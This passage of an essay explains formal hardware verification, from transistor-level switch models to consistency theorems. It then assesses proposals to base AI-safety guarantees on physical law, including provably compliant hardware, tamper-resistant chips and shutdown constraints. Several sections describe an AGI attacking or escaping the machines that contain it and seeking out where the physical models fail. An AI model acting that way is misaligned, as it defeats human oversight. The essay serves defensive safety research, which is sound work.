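# Treating laws of physics as axioms in proofs about physical devices

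## What a proof about a device says

Formal hardware verification uses mathematical proof to check whether the design of a computer chip or other device does what it should. The usual alternative is testing, in which engineers feed the design some inputs, often in simulation, and check the outputs. Even a circuit of moderate size has far too many possible inputs to try them all, so testing leaves cases unexamined. A proof covers all the cases together, much as the proof of Pythagoras's theorem covers every right-angled triangle. Researchers, many of them at the University of Cambridge, worked out how to do this for circuits in the 1980s. In *Modelling Hardware in Higher Order Logic*, Melham and Norrish list Intel, AMD and Sun among the companies that went on to use it.

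Some people concerned with the safety of advanced AI now want guarantees about chips and machines to start from the laws of physics. They argue that no adversary, however clever, can break a physical law or a theorem. Whether that can work depends a good deal on what a proof about a device establishes.

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its axioms, which are the statements it takes as given, but it does not show that the axioms are true of the world. A proof about a device also needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the device must do or must never do, and a description, which is a formal account of the device's parts, materials and connections. *Formalizing abstraction mechanisms for hardware verification in higher order logic* (Melham, 1990) sets out the work in four steps: write the specification, write a rule for the behaviour of each kind of component,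 combine those rules according to the wiring, and prove that the combination satisfies the specification.

Such proofs are long and dull, and people make mistakes in them. Researchers therefore write them in a proof assistant, software such as Lean or HOL that checks every step. Cohn reports in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that the proofs about one deliberately simple microprocessor took several million elementary steps.

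### Levels of description

A chip can be described at many levels, called abstraction levels, each of which hides detail of the level beneath. A physicist could describe it as atoms and electrons in silicon and metal. A circuit designer sees transistors, which act roughly as electrically controlled switches. A few transistors make a logic gate, a circuit that computes something simple, such as whether both inputs are 1. Many gates together make registers and arithmetic units. A programmer works at the top level and sees only instructions such as "add these two numbers".

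Because devices are described in layers, verifiers can prove once that a certain arrangement of gates behaves as an adder, then use the adder as a component in proofs one level up. In those proofs, the adder's specification serves as the rule for how it behaves. The drawback is that a proof at one level does not check anything below it.

Cohn's proof about the Viper microprocessor shows how much the level of description can matter. Engineers at the UK Ministry of Defence's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment designed Viper for work such as civil aviation and the control of nuclear plants. Cohn proved that its "major state" level, which breaks each instruction into a sequence of events, agrees with the top-level account of what the instructions do. But the same symbol stood for the arithmetic unit at both levels, and the proof never used its definition, so the theorem would have held even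 if the unit could not add. Cohn advises never calling a device "verified" without naming the level.

### The form of the theorem

Whatever the level, a theorem about a device has this shape:

> laws AND description AND conditions of use IMPLY specification

The laws are rules about every component of a given kind. The description records which components this device has and how they are connected. The conditions of use specify what the device's surroundings must provide and what they must not do. For instance, Cohn's results on a more detailed model of Viper assumed that nobody reset the machine in the middle of an instruction, and that a time-out counter was not already at its maximum when the instruction began. Such conditions appear explicitly in the theorem, to the left of "imply", but Cohn worried that advertisements leave them out.

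Melham writes nearly the same statement as C ⊃ (M ⊃ S), where ⊃ means "implies", C is the conditions, S is the specification, and M combines the laws and the description. Keeping the laws separate is useful because the laws of physics would be among them.

### A proof that an inverter works

An inverter is about the smallest circuit worth a proof. It has one input and one output, which must be opposites. In CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips, it takes two transistors of opposite kinds. *Why higher-order logic is a good formalisation for specifying and verifying hardware* (Gordon, 1985) uses the inverter as an example, and it became a standard one in the Cambridge work that followed, including *Hardware verification using higher-order logic* (Camilleri, Gordon and Melham, 1986).

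The proof uses the switch model, in which every wire carries either 0 or 1 and every transistor is an ideal switch. A transistor has two ends and a control terminal, whose name, confusingly, is also "gate". The model has four laws:

- Power: the wire carries 1.
- Ground: the wire carries 0.
- N-transistor: if the gate is 1, the two ends are equal.
- P-transistor: if the gate is 0, the two ends are equal.

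When a switch is open, its law imposes nothing, and the two ends may agree or differ.

Now the description. Call the input *i* and the output *o*. A P-transistor runs between *o* and a wire *p*, which goes to power. An N-transistor runs between *o* and a wire *q*, which goes to ground. The input goes to both gates. Connecting components amounts to joining their laws with "and", since the values on the wires have to satisfy all the laws at once. The wires *p* and *q* are internal, so the description requires only that some values for them exist:

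> for some *p* and *q*: *p* = 1, and *q* = 0, and (if *i* = 1 then *o* = *q*), and (if *i* = 0 then *o* = *p*)

Since *p* can only be 1 and *q* can only be 0, one can put those values in and drop the two wires:

> (if *i* = 1 then *o* = 0) and (if *i* = 0 then *o* = 1)

The input is either 1 or 0, so this amounts to *o* = not *i*, which is the specification. The steps are also reversible, so the description and the specification are equivalent, which is more than the general form requires.

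The proof has no conditions of use, because the model already allows only a clean 0 or 1 on a wire. When Melham redid the proof with a third value, for signals too weak to operate a transistor reliably, the result held only if the input was not one of those weak signals.

The method in this toy example also works on real hardware. Paulson (2023), in *Mike Gordon and hardware verification*, credits Gordon with discovering that it works in exactly the same way whether the parts are single transistors or blocks of thousands. Melham and Norrish report its use on a commercial library of CMOS cells and on several complete microprocessors.

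The laws relate values to each other and contain no notion of cause. Melham recounts a remark by the computer scientist Tony Hoare that if you put a 1 on one end of an N-transistor and a 0 on the other, it seems to follow that this will make the gate 0. The logic does require a 0 on the gate. But forcing the two ends to different values does not switch a real transistor off, and a circuit that does this can behave in a way the model cannot represent.

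### When the assumptions contradict each other

Suppose a designer builds the inverter with two N-transistors by mistake, one running to power and the other to ground. The description reduces to:

> (if *i* = 1 then *o* = 1) and (if *i* = 1 then *o* = 0)

In hardware, an input of 1 would turn on both transistors and connect power directly to ground. In the logic, no value of *o* satisfies both clauses when *i* = 1, so the description is equivalent to "*i* = 0". Every statement beginning "if the input is 1" is therefore a theorem. One such theorem is that if the input is 1, the output is 0, which is half of the inverter's specification. Another is that if the input is 1, the output is 1.

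The extreme case is a short circuit that joins power directly to ground. One wire must carry both 1 and 0, so no values satisfy the description, and the description implies every specification. This follows from ordinary logic, where "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, and is not a fault in HOL or Lean. Winskel, in *Models and logic of MOS circuits*, treats this as a major deficiency of the approach. Paulson is less concerned, observing that a chip with such a fault would melt but at least would not deliver a wrong answer.

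Melham's practical remedy, which he credits to M. Fourman, is to prove a separate consistency theorem. A weak version requires only that at least one combination of values satisfy the description. The faulty inverter passes that test because its description can be satisfied when the input is 0. A stronger version requires that for every input there be some output satisfying the description. The correct inverter passes this test, but the faulty one fails. Melham adds that most published proofs skipped this step because their models were obviously consistent. That is reasonable for two transistors but much less so for a large design. Winskel objected that the stronger test needs a clear division of the wires into inputs and outputs, which not every circuit has, and that it does not account for voltages between high and low, which can occur harmlessly in a working design.

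A contradiction does more damage among the axioms of a logic than among the hypotheses of a theorem. The Cambridge researchers defined terms such as "N-transistor" rather than adding their transistor laws to HOL as axioms. They made the device's description a hypothesis of the theorem, so a contradiction in the description makes only that theorem vacuous. If they had instead declared as axioms that a certain wire carries 1 and that it carries 0, every statement in the system would have become provable, including 0 = 1. Melham insisted on definitions for this reason. Anyone who wants to treat laws of physics as axioms faces the same choice, and the cautious option is to write the laws as hypotheses of each theorem, where a reader can see them.

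### Valid proofs and true assumptions

A proof can fail to show that a device meets its specification, either because the specification does not follow from the assumptions or because the assumptions are not true of the device. These problems call for different kinds of checking.

Computers can now check whether enormous proofs are valid. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that its theorem is exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers from different authors had accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof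 of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof depends on only Lean's three standard axioms, which are general principles of mathematics such as the axiom of choice.

The checkers are software and can have bugs. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), powerful AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and there was a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel, the small program that has to accept every proof, and in other checkers. Breitner responded by writing a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Doubts about validity remain possible, but people know how to reduce them with further proofs of this kind.

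None of that machinery shows whether an assumption is true. Melham gives a simple example, an N-transistor whose gate is permanently connected to power. In the switch model its two ends always have the same value, so one can validly prove that it is equivalent to a plain wire. But a real N-transistor passes a high voltage imperfectly, and this "wire" can deliver a 1 too weak to switch the next transistor. The problem is that the model's law for N-transistors is not accurate enough. A consistency theorem would not have caught this, because the assumptions are consistent.

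Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, make the general point by distinguishing proofs, which are deductive, from claims about the security of real systems, which are inductive and rest on observation. They cite row-hammer, an attack that alters a memory cell by repeatedly accessing cells near it. A formal model of a computer may assume that only a write to a cell can change that cell. Row-hammer makes this assumption false, although a proof based on the model remains valid.

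A cruder model is not always worse. Paulson notes that the switch model ignores delays, capacitance, overheating and how many inputs one output can drive. Designers deal with those using other tools. He thinks a model has to be simple enough for people to understand, including its limits. Gordon's simple models have lasted, while Winskel's more elaborate ones, which track signal strength, seem not to have caught on. Melham wants models to be as accurate as possible but accepts a simple one where engineers have good evidence that it suits a conservative style of circuit. In either case, the proof relies on a model that is justified by experience with real circuits.

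### Putting physics in place of the switch rules

To rely on physical laws instead, one would have to prove each switch rule rather than assume it. For the N-transistor, the laws would be equations for charges and fields in silicon. The description would have to give the transistor's materials and dimensions, and the conditions of use would include ranges of temperature and supply voltage. The proof would have to show that when the gate voltage is high enough, the two ends settle close enough to the same voltage, soon enough, for the rule "if the gate is 1, the two ends are equal" to be safe to use. The pass-transistor example above indicates that the rule would need further conditions before it could be proved.

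People have done this between neighbouring levels. *Relating Two Models of Hardware* (Winskel, 1987) gives general conditions on a circuit under which whatever holds in Gordon's simple model also holds in a more accurate one. Melham proved that a circuit correct in the three-valued model is correct in the switch model, and that the two models agree only under certain conditions. In both cases, the more accurate model still describes switches, which is far above the level of atoms. Winskel regarded the precise models of physics as a last resort, often far too detailed, since a designer cannot dictate the exact resistance or capacitance of a part and a good design has to tolerate variation in manufacture. A description used with physical laws would therefore have to give ranges for such values, and the proof would have to hold across all of them.

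Physicists have begun to record what formal proofs about their own theories assume. *Axioms for physical reasoning* (2026) uses Lean to treat the Seiberg–Witten solution, a result in theoretical physics. It separates the mathematics it assumes without proof from its physical postulates, and calls the two together the trusted base, which is everything a reader has to believe to accept the result. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) adds that the physical value of a formal result depends on how well the checked statement matches the scientific claim behind it.

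For a chip, the trusted base of a proof from physical law would consist of five premises. The first is that the laws hold. The second is that the device model, meaning the simplified equations or rules for a component such as a transistor, follows from the laws. The third is that the digital model, in which every signal is 0 or 1 and changes at definite times, follows from the device model. The fourth is that nothing relevant is left out, and the fifth is that this particular chip fits its description. A proof assistant could in principle check the second and third, because they are claims that one thing follows from another, but the other three are claims about the world.

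## The proposal to base hardware guarantees on physical law

The idea of basing hardware guarantees on physical law comes mainly from Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, who founded Beneficial AI Research. They worry that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can do, or a person using it, will attack the machines that should keep it in check. Testing can find flaws in those machines but cannot show that none remain. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only remedy, because no AGI, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible.

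Checking a proof is easy, even when finding it is extremely hard. Metamath, a language for formal proofs, has a checker of only about 300 lines of Python. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, and run the program only if the checker accepts the proof. The weak point is the hardware, because the checker offers no protection if somebody can force the chip to skip it.

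### Provable contracts

Tegmark and Omohundro use the term *provably compliant hardware* for hardware that provably meets a formal specification. Their examples include a lock that opens if and only if someone uses the correct key, and a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI) that runs only programs that come with a proof of compliance. A *provable contract* is secure hardware that checks an action against a specification before allowing it. It generalises blockchain "smart contracts", which are programs that carry out transactions automatically once certain conditions hold.

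Suppose terrorists use an AGI to design a deadly virus and hire a laboratory to make it. Under the proposal, the laboratory's DNA synthesis machine would not operate without a proof of safety, and the GPUs that ran the AGI would have a similar check. Omohundro has since explained that the machine need not determine which sequences are dangerous. A biosafety board could keep a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would make only those. That specification is easy to write, but it is much harder to stop somebody with physical access to the machine, tools and a lot of AI help from bypassing the check.

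Courts enforce ordinary contracts by threatening sanctions. Tegmark and Omohundro want contracts that hold because it is "provably physically impossible" for the system to violate them. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk a few months later, Tegmark (2023) contrasts this strong sense of proof, in which the laws of physics make the harm impossible, with the weak sense of persuading a judge.

The two authors want to build on tamper-resistant chips and on zeroisation, in which a device erases its cryptographic keys when it detects an intruder. They accept that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any device, so they aim to stop the attacker from taking it over. They are less clear about how much they hope to prove. In one paragraph they ask for hardware that is provably safe against "specified levels of attack", and then for proofs that a device will detect every physically possible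 attack. The second goal is far more demanding, because nobody has a list of all physically possible attacks.

None of this hardware exists yet, and the paper ends with a list of unsolved problems. The most relevant here is number 9.7, which concerns the step from physics to computation. Tegmark and Omohundro write that a classical or quantum computation can approximate the behaviour of any physical system. The difficulty they see is in bounding the errors of that approximation and translating them into bounds on what the system does. In a chip, the computation is made of 0s and 1s, while the physical system is electric charge moving through silicon. A proof about the computation applies to the silicon only if someone has shown how much the two can differ. They suggest formalising the hierarchy of approximations that physicists already use, as Thorne and Blandford's textbook *Modern Classical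 Physics* presents it.

### An earlier and more cautious version

Much of the proposal dates back ten years further. In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, Omohundro (2013) recommends building formal models of the hardware and proving within them that programs obey certain constraints. For example, an early AI system might provably run only on specified hardware and shut down reliably under specified conditions.

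Omohundro was cautious about the physical side at the time. "Theorems are only as good as the models they are based on," he wrote, and a system trying to break its constraints would look for states where the model was inaccurate. Cryptographers already knew of this problem. Researchers had recently shown that one virtual machine (a simulated computer) could use information from the processor's instruction cache to extract a decryption key from another on the same physical computer, although the two were supposedly separate.

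He concluded that people can constrain purely digital systems precisely but physical systems only probabilistically, since a cosmic ray might flip a bit of memory. At best, they can set a strict bound on the probability of a bad outcome. Even that bound can fail under attack, because an adversary will try to push the device out of the conditions in which the usual probabilities apply. As a fallback, he wanted systems to shut themselves down whenever the temperature or another environmental variable left a narrow range. He also wanted designers to give AI systems goals that gave them no reason to break their constraints.

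By 2023 the main claim had become physical impossibility, and probabilities appeared mostly in the list of unsolved problems. The 2013 version is easier to defend. If a cosmic ray flips the bit that records whether a signature is valid, the machine may accept a forged signature without violating any law of physics. For a device that stores its decisions in physical memory, "extremely improbable" is about the most that a proof could establish.

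### What advocates have said since 2023

In *Provable AI Safety* (2024), the announcement of a May 2024 seminar, Omohundro calls the laws of physics and mathematical proof "the only two guaranteed principles" for constraining powerful AGI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Tegmark and Omohundro, appeared the same month and presents a broader framework. In this framework, a safety guarantee has three components: a world model that predicts the effects of an AI's actions, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows how well the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model.

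Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety they would give. At Level 4, people have formally verified that the models are "sound abstractions" of fundamental physical laws. An abstraction relates a detailed system to a simplified one through a rule that matches each detailed state to one or more simplified states. It is sound if the simplified system can do everything the detailed one can. More exactly, any simplified state that can be reached by taking a detailed step and then simplifying must also be reachable by simplifying first and then taking a simplified step. The simplified system may also allow events that never happen in the detailed one. If the abstraction is sound, a proof that no run of the simplified system is unsafe also holds for the detailed system.

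Dalrymple and colleagues describe this approach as very ambitious and immensely complex computationally. They add that the specification must require the system never to leave the physical theories' domain of validity, the conditions in which the theories are known to be accurate. In a footnote, they concede that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Similarly, the laws of physics don't determine where a manufacturer has put the transistors on a chip.

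Another footnote gives a formula for how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model for *n* steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is one tick of a one-gigahertz hardware clock and ε is one in a billion, the guaranteed probability falls to about 37% after one second. A useful guarantee would need a far smaller ε, and ε would have to stay that small even when an attacker chooses the conditions.

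For hardware, the framework adopts Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to start with simple components, including microprocessors with "physics-based proofs" that they meet their specifications, and combine them into larger verified systems. The stated reason is that attackers have already hacked formally verified systems through the physical properties of the underlying hardware.

*Provably Safe AI*, an August 2024 essay by Goldhaber and Omohundro, again calls for formal methods "grounded in mathematical physics". They expected replacing insecure hardware to be a much larger project than replacing insecure software. They also reported that many researchers thought AI would prove theorems as well as people with PhDs in about two years. AI has since gone well beyond that. Alpöge found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, Anthropic's AI. A shortage of proofs is therefore becoming a weaker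 objection to the plan, and more of the doubt now concerns what the proofs assume.

Omohundro answered critics again in early 2025, after one had called formal methods overrated. He argued that proofs about the software are enough if an adversary can reach a device only through its intended digital channels. Defending against physical attacks, he said, requires a model of the physical device and a proof that it is secure against a whole class of adversaries, which he acknowledged goes beyond today's common practice.

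By the end of 2025, Tegmark was emphasising software. His second talk titled *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) promotes "vericoding", in which a person writes a specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and 27% in Lean. The talk does not mention hardware or physical law. Omohundro kept to the original plan. His *Regulating AGI*, announced in November 2025, proposes provable contracts as a new basis for regulation. He argues that liability law will fail against an AGI that can get past cybersecurity and hide its origins.

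Engineers and policy researchers have worked on more specific designs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which develops a concept of Dalrymple's, proposes putting an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that verifies how people use the chip and can enforce rules about its use. If the enclosure detects an intrusion, the device wipes its secrets, if necessary by permanently blowing fuses. According to a survey of such schemes, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), reaching a high standard of physical security "could take several years". The survey finds a substantial but narrowing gap between the security of current chips and the security needed to withstand a state with physical access to them.

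### Three readings of "physics as axioms"

Advocates appeal to physics in at least three ways, and the guarantees they could get differ a great deal.

The most ambitious reading is derivation, in which a proof would start from the fundamental laws and a description of the device and end with the specification. Level 4 world models and "physics-based proofs" for microprocessors both fit this reading, and so does problem 9.7, which is to find the error bounds that a derivation would need. In 2024 Omohundro gave the example of row-hammer, an attack on memory cells. He would build a formal model of the memory chip's electrodynamics, use it to characterise every pattern of accesses that can flip a bit, and have an AI rewrite programs so that they provably never produce those patterns. He thinks the laws needed for such a proof are already known, citing the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that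 known laws cover everything in everyday life.

One might object that nobody could simulate a chip atom by atom. Omohundro replies that a proof does not have to simulate anything, and he offers the example of a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass *m*, the spring has stiffness *k*, and *x* is the distance from rest, the law of motion is

> *m* d²*x*/d*t*² = −*kx*

It follows that the total energy, *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*², where *v* is the speed, never changes. Since ½*mv*² cannot be negative, ½*kx*² cannot exceed *E*, so the weight can never be further than √(2*E*/*k*) from its rest position. This bound holds for all time, and proving it does not require calculating the weight's path. This is a fair reply, but a spring has only one moving part and a convenient conserved quantity. A chip has billions of transistors, and its designers would need to find bounds tight enough to separate a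 0 from a 1.

Omohundro does not expect an unbroken chain of deduction. He thinks physicists cannot yet formally justify two of the large steps in their subject: from quantum equations to the statistics of measurements, and from the motion of individual particles to statistical mechanics. Experiments strongly support both. He would add the missing assumptions as axioms, but admits this is risky if an adversary can control matter finely enough to violate them.

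A second way to use physical law is as a limit on any device, whatever its design. No signal travels faster than light, and no machine produces energy from nothing. Tegmark's remark that an AI can never violate the laws of physics supports this reading, as does Omohundro's slogan about the two guaranteed principles. He has also suggested calculating how much time and energy an AI would need to leave the domain where known physics is valid, for instance by making a black hole. The advantage of such limits is that they apply even when we don't know what is inside the device. But they rule out very little of what the proposal is meant to prevent. For example, they allow GPUs that run programs without checking any proof, as current GPUs do.

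In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro write that compliant hardware can no more run non-compliant code than the universe can operate a perpetual motion machine. This is an analogy, though it looks like an appeal to outer limits. They mean that, for a program, the rules of the hardware are as fixed as the laws of physics are for people. That is true if the hardware enforces its rules, but the analogy gives no reason to believe that it does.

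The third reading takes engineers' design rules as axioms. Omohundro used bridges as an example in a 2024 reply to Andrew Dickson, who doubts that formal proof can give strong guarantees about the physical world. Engineers know how to build bridges that stand for a very long time. They have structural rules, equations, tables of material properties, and a good idea of when the equations apply. One could write the rules and a particular design in Lean, and "this design follows the rules" would become a theorem. Anybody could check the proof without trusting the engineer. Omohundro later said something similar about chips, whose makers rely on design rules that give strong guarantees of the intended behaviour.

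In this case, the theorem shows only that the design on paper obeys the rules. The belief that bridges obeying the rules stay up comes from physics and a lot of testing and experience. Hardware verifiers already do something similar, since Gordon's switch model is also a simple rule supported by experience with real circuits.

Another critic pointed out that the rules work for people who want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could search for a design that follows every rule and still collapses. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices would probably not hold up against powerful adversaries and that safety would need a much higher standard. This is a significant concession, because the threat of such adversaries was the reason for turning to physics. Design rules are tested on the kinds of design that people had ordinary reasons to build, and an adversary can choose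 a different kind.

### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that there is no safe alternative to proof. They cite Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models has a proof. Even the largest computers have only a finite number of states, so they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, "there must be a way to violate it". They add that a powerful AGI may well find that way, and that a malicious one will use it.

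In logic, a model of a set of axioms is any situation, real or imaginary, in which all the axioms are true. The theorem, which concerns a standard system called first-order logic, guarantees a proof of any statement that is true in every model of the axioms. If a statement has no proof, then it is false in at least one model, but that model may be imaginary.

If we remove the law for P-transistors from the axioms for the inverter in the previous section, we can no longer prove that an input of 0 gives an output of 1, because the remaining laws also allow an output of 0. A real inverter would still work, so the missing proof shows only that the axioms are too weak.

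Tegmark and Omohundro are right about one important case, in which the axioms completely describe a finite machine, giving every state and, for each input an attacker could supply, every possible next state. One can then search all the states the machine can reach, without needing Gödel's theorem. The search either finds an unsafe state or amounts to a proof that the machine cannot reach one.

For a real device, the search may be hopelessly long, since a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. A proof can therefore exist that nobody will ever find by searching, so failure to find one is weak evidence of danger. And although the digital model has finitely many states, the voltages and temperatures in a physical chip vary continuously, and an attacker can manipulate those too.

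If a description allows unlimited memory, Gödel's better-known incompleteness theorem also limits what can be proved. For example, an idealised computer could search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and unlock a door if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the door will stay locked for ever, but this cannot be proved from the axioms.

In his 2025 reply, Omohundro made the weaker and much more plausible claim that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. This claim rests on the long record of bugs in unverified complex systems and does not depend on Gödel's results.

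A proof does not rule out effects that its axioms omit. Any useful proof that a device stays safe must assume that nothing besides the effects it models can change the device's state, since otherwise the axioms allow situations in which something does. Row-hammer violated an assumption of this kind.

A proof can miss physical effects because its axioms have no terms for them. For example, one can validly prove that a secret key never appears on any of a chip's output wires if neither the axioms nor the specification mentions power, yet the chip's power consumption may still reveal the key. Such omissions are probably the best argument for starting from physics, because the fundamental equations cover heat, power and radiation whether or not the designer thought of them. But the physical description would still have to include the chip's surroundings, and the specification would have to define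 a leak in physical terms.

### What a derivation from physical law must assume

Consider the chip that guards a DNA synthesis machine and should pass on only the sequences on the permitted list. To conclude from physical law that the actual chip will do this, one needs all five premises:

1. **The laws hold.** The equations for charges, fields and matter are accurate in every condition the chip will meet, including conditions that an attacker can create.
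2. **The device model follows from them.** Given the materials and dimensions of a transistor, the laws imply the simplified equations that engineers use for it, with a known limit on the error.
3. **The digital model follows from the device model.** Those equations imply that each signal is clearly 0 or 1 whenever the circuit reads it, across the permitted range of temperatures and supply voltages.
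4. **Nothing relevant is left out.** No radiation, neighbouring component or attacker's probe can influence the chip in a way that the description and the conditions of use ignore.
5. **This chip fits its description.** The factory built what the designers drew, and nobody has altered it since.

An argument from outer limits needs little more than the first premise, so it is secure but proves little about the synthesis machine. An argument from design rules replaces the first two premises, and often the third, with test results, but it still depends on the last two.

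## Whether the known laws of physics can serve as axioms

Using the laws of physics as axioms requires knowing the laws and stating them precisely enough for a proof to start from them. Physicists have made much more progress on knowing the laws than on stating them that precisely.

### Carroll's argument for the Core Theory

The Standard Model of particle physics describes the known elementary particles and every known force between them except gravity, which general relativity describes. Physicists can combine the two theories where gravity is weak, and they call the result the Core Theory, but nobody knows how to combine them where gravity is extremely strong, as in a black hole.

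Carroll (2021) argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that the Core Theory contains all the laws underlying everyday life, including chemistry, biology and technology. "Supervenes" means that nothing in the everyday world could be different unless something in the underlying quantum fields were different too. His claim covers one level of description under a limited range of conditions, and he doesn't think physics is nearly finished.

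The argument depends on a feature of modern physical theories. The Core Theory is an effective field theory, which means that it describes what happens below some energy Λ and leaves open what happens above it. Unknown physics above Λ, such as very heavy particles, can still influence events at a lower energy *E*, but its influence shrinks as the gap grows:

> size of the correction ≈ (*E*/Λ)ⁿ

The power *n* depends on the kind of effect and is often 2. Carroll puts Λ at about 10¹¹ electronvolts, an energy that particle accelerators have explored thoroughly. An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it is accelerated through one volt. Breaking a chemical bond takes less than 10 electronvolts. With *E* = 10 electronvolts and *n* = 2, the correction is about one part in 10²⁰.

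The weak force, which is part of the Core Theory, shows how little heavy particles can affect ordinary matter. The particles that carry it have masses equivalent to 8 or 9 × 10¹⁰ electronvolts. It does almost nothing in ordinary matter except cause certain radioactive decays, which we notice only because no other force can cause them.

Unlike most theories, an effective field theory comes with an estimate of the domain in which it is valid. Nothing in Newton's law of gravity, by contrast, indicates that it fails for objects moving at nearly the speed of light. Carroll argues that once experiments have tested an effective field theory throughout its estimated domain, we can be confident that it will keep working there.

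The formula does not rule out unknown particles that are light, or unknown forces that act over long distances. For those, Carroll relies on experiments. In quantum field theory, if a new particle can exert a force on electrons or nuclei, collisions between electrons or nuclei can create it. Accelerators would therefore have revealed any particle that interacted strongly enough to matter in daily life. Physicists have also looked for extra forces between ordinary objects, and any that remain undetected must be too weak to matter. Dark matter may well consist of unknown particles, but they hardly affect the matter in a chip.

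Carroll says that this argument is not a proof. It assumes that quantum field theory is the right kind of theory at these energies, and a failure of quantum mechanics itself would not have to obey the formula. He thinks sceptics should say how they would change the Core Theory's equation without spoiling its agreement with experiments. That seems a fair rule for scientific debate. Someone who wants a guarantee against a superhuman adversary might reasonably ask for more, but no general claim about matter has better support.

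### Agreement that nobody has computed

When Omohundro used Carroll's paper in 2024 to defend physics-based proofs, Oliver Habryka, who runs an organisation that hosts online forums about AI safety, offered to bet against it. He objected mainly that nobody can calculate what the Core Theory implies for most everyday phenomena, so nobody would know if turbulence, or the behaviour of some material in a factory, contradicted the Standard Model.

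Habryka's example was freezing water. Someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen an experiment on ice would have no idea that water under high pressure freezes into unusual forms such as "ice VII". Physicists use measurements of ice to choose the approximations that get them from quantum fields to ice. Habryka added that the flaws in an old theory often become visible only after a better one exists. Before relativity, he said, the small errors in Newton's predictions for the planets could pass for measurement error. This is not quite right, since astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit differed slightly from Newton's predictions, more than fifty years before Einstein explained why.

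Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, defended a narrow version of Carroll's claim. He thinks that running the Standard Model on a computer of unlimited power, with no approximations and nothing to adjust, would give the right freezing point for water. He argued that gravity between molecules and the weak force are both far too weak to matter. The strong force holds nuclei together. Supercomputers can calculate the mass of a proton from the theory of the strong force, but an oxygen nucleus, with its 16 protons and neutrons, is far beyond them.

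That leaves nuclei, electrons and light, which quantum electrodynamics describes. Two different ways of measuring its central constant agree to about one part in 10⁸, and its predictions for helium atoms are accurate to a few parts per million. Byrnes thinks it would be hard to invent an unknown effect that appeared only in very large collections of atoms without also disturbing some precise measurement on a simpler system. Experiments show, for instance, that the charges of the proton and the electron cancel to within one part in 10²¹.

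Byrnes also considered whether physicists tune their calculations to get the right answers. For decades, the main practical method for calculating the band gap of a semiconductor (the energy that frees an electron to carry current) gave values that were too small. Everyone in the field knew this, and they did not accept ad hoc corrections that would have hidden the error. Byrnes takes this as a sign of honesty, and I see no reason to disagree. But the example is also a problem for Omohundro, because an honest calculation gave the wrong number for a property on which every transistor depends, even though nothing was wrong with the laws it started from.

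Omohundro replied that any clear conflict with the Core Theory would be enormous news. When different measurements of the proton's radius disagreed by about 4%, physicists wrote hundreds of articles before apparently resolving the puzzle. But physicists could calculate what to expect in that case, and Habryka was asking about cases where they can't. Byrnes's argument answers Habryka's objection better, because it gives a reason to expect agreement even where nobody has done the calculation.

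Habryka also pointed out that cosmic rays can carry far more than 10¹¹ electronvolts. Omohundro answered that most carry between 10⁶ and 10⁹, and that adversaries would struggle to make very energetic particles. The Large Hadron Collider needs a 27-kilometre ring of magnets to reach 1.3 × 10¹³ electronvolts. Strong gravity is even harder to arrange, since the nearest known black hole is 1,560 light years away. The practical problem with cosmic rays is still that they flip bits, which they do without breaking any known law of physics.

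A more philosophical doubt concerns the grounds for believing that large things depend entirely on small ones. *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) traces the belief to experience with everyday objects, such as cloth woven from threads. Scientists then found that it held down to atoms, but quantum field theory deals with much smaller scales, where everyday intuitions may fail. This worry seems mild for hardware, because proofs about a chip only need its behaviour to depend on its atoms and electrons, and there is a great deal of evidence that it does.

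Carroll is probably right, then, that the Core Theory is true of the matter in a chip. Habryka is also right that people can calculate very little from it directly, and Byrnes said he probably agreed with Habryka about formal verification. The premise that the laws hold depends only on Carroll's claim, and getting from the laws to a model of a transistor is a separate problem.

### Revised laws and idealised laws

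The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised a different objection in a 2010 essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He wrote that real computers are physical, and that our best understanding of physics "seems to radically change from time to time". A safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories.

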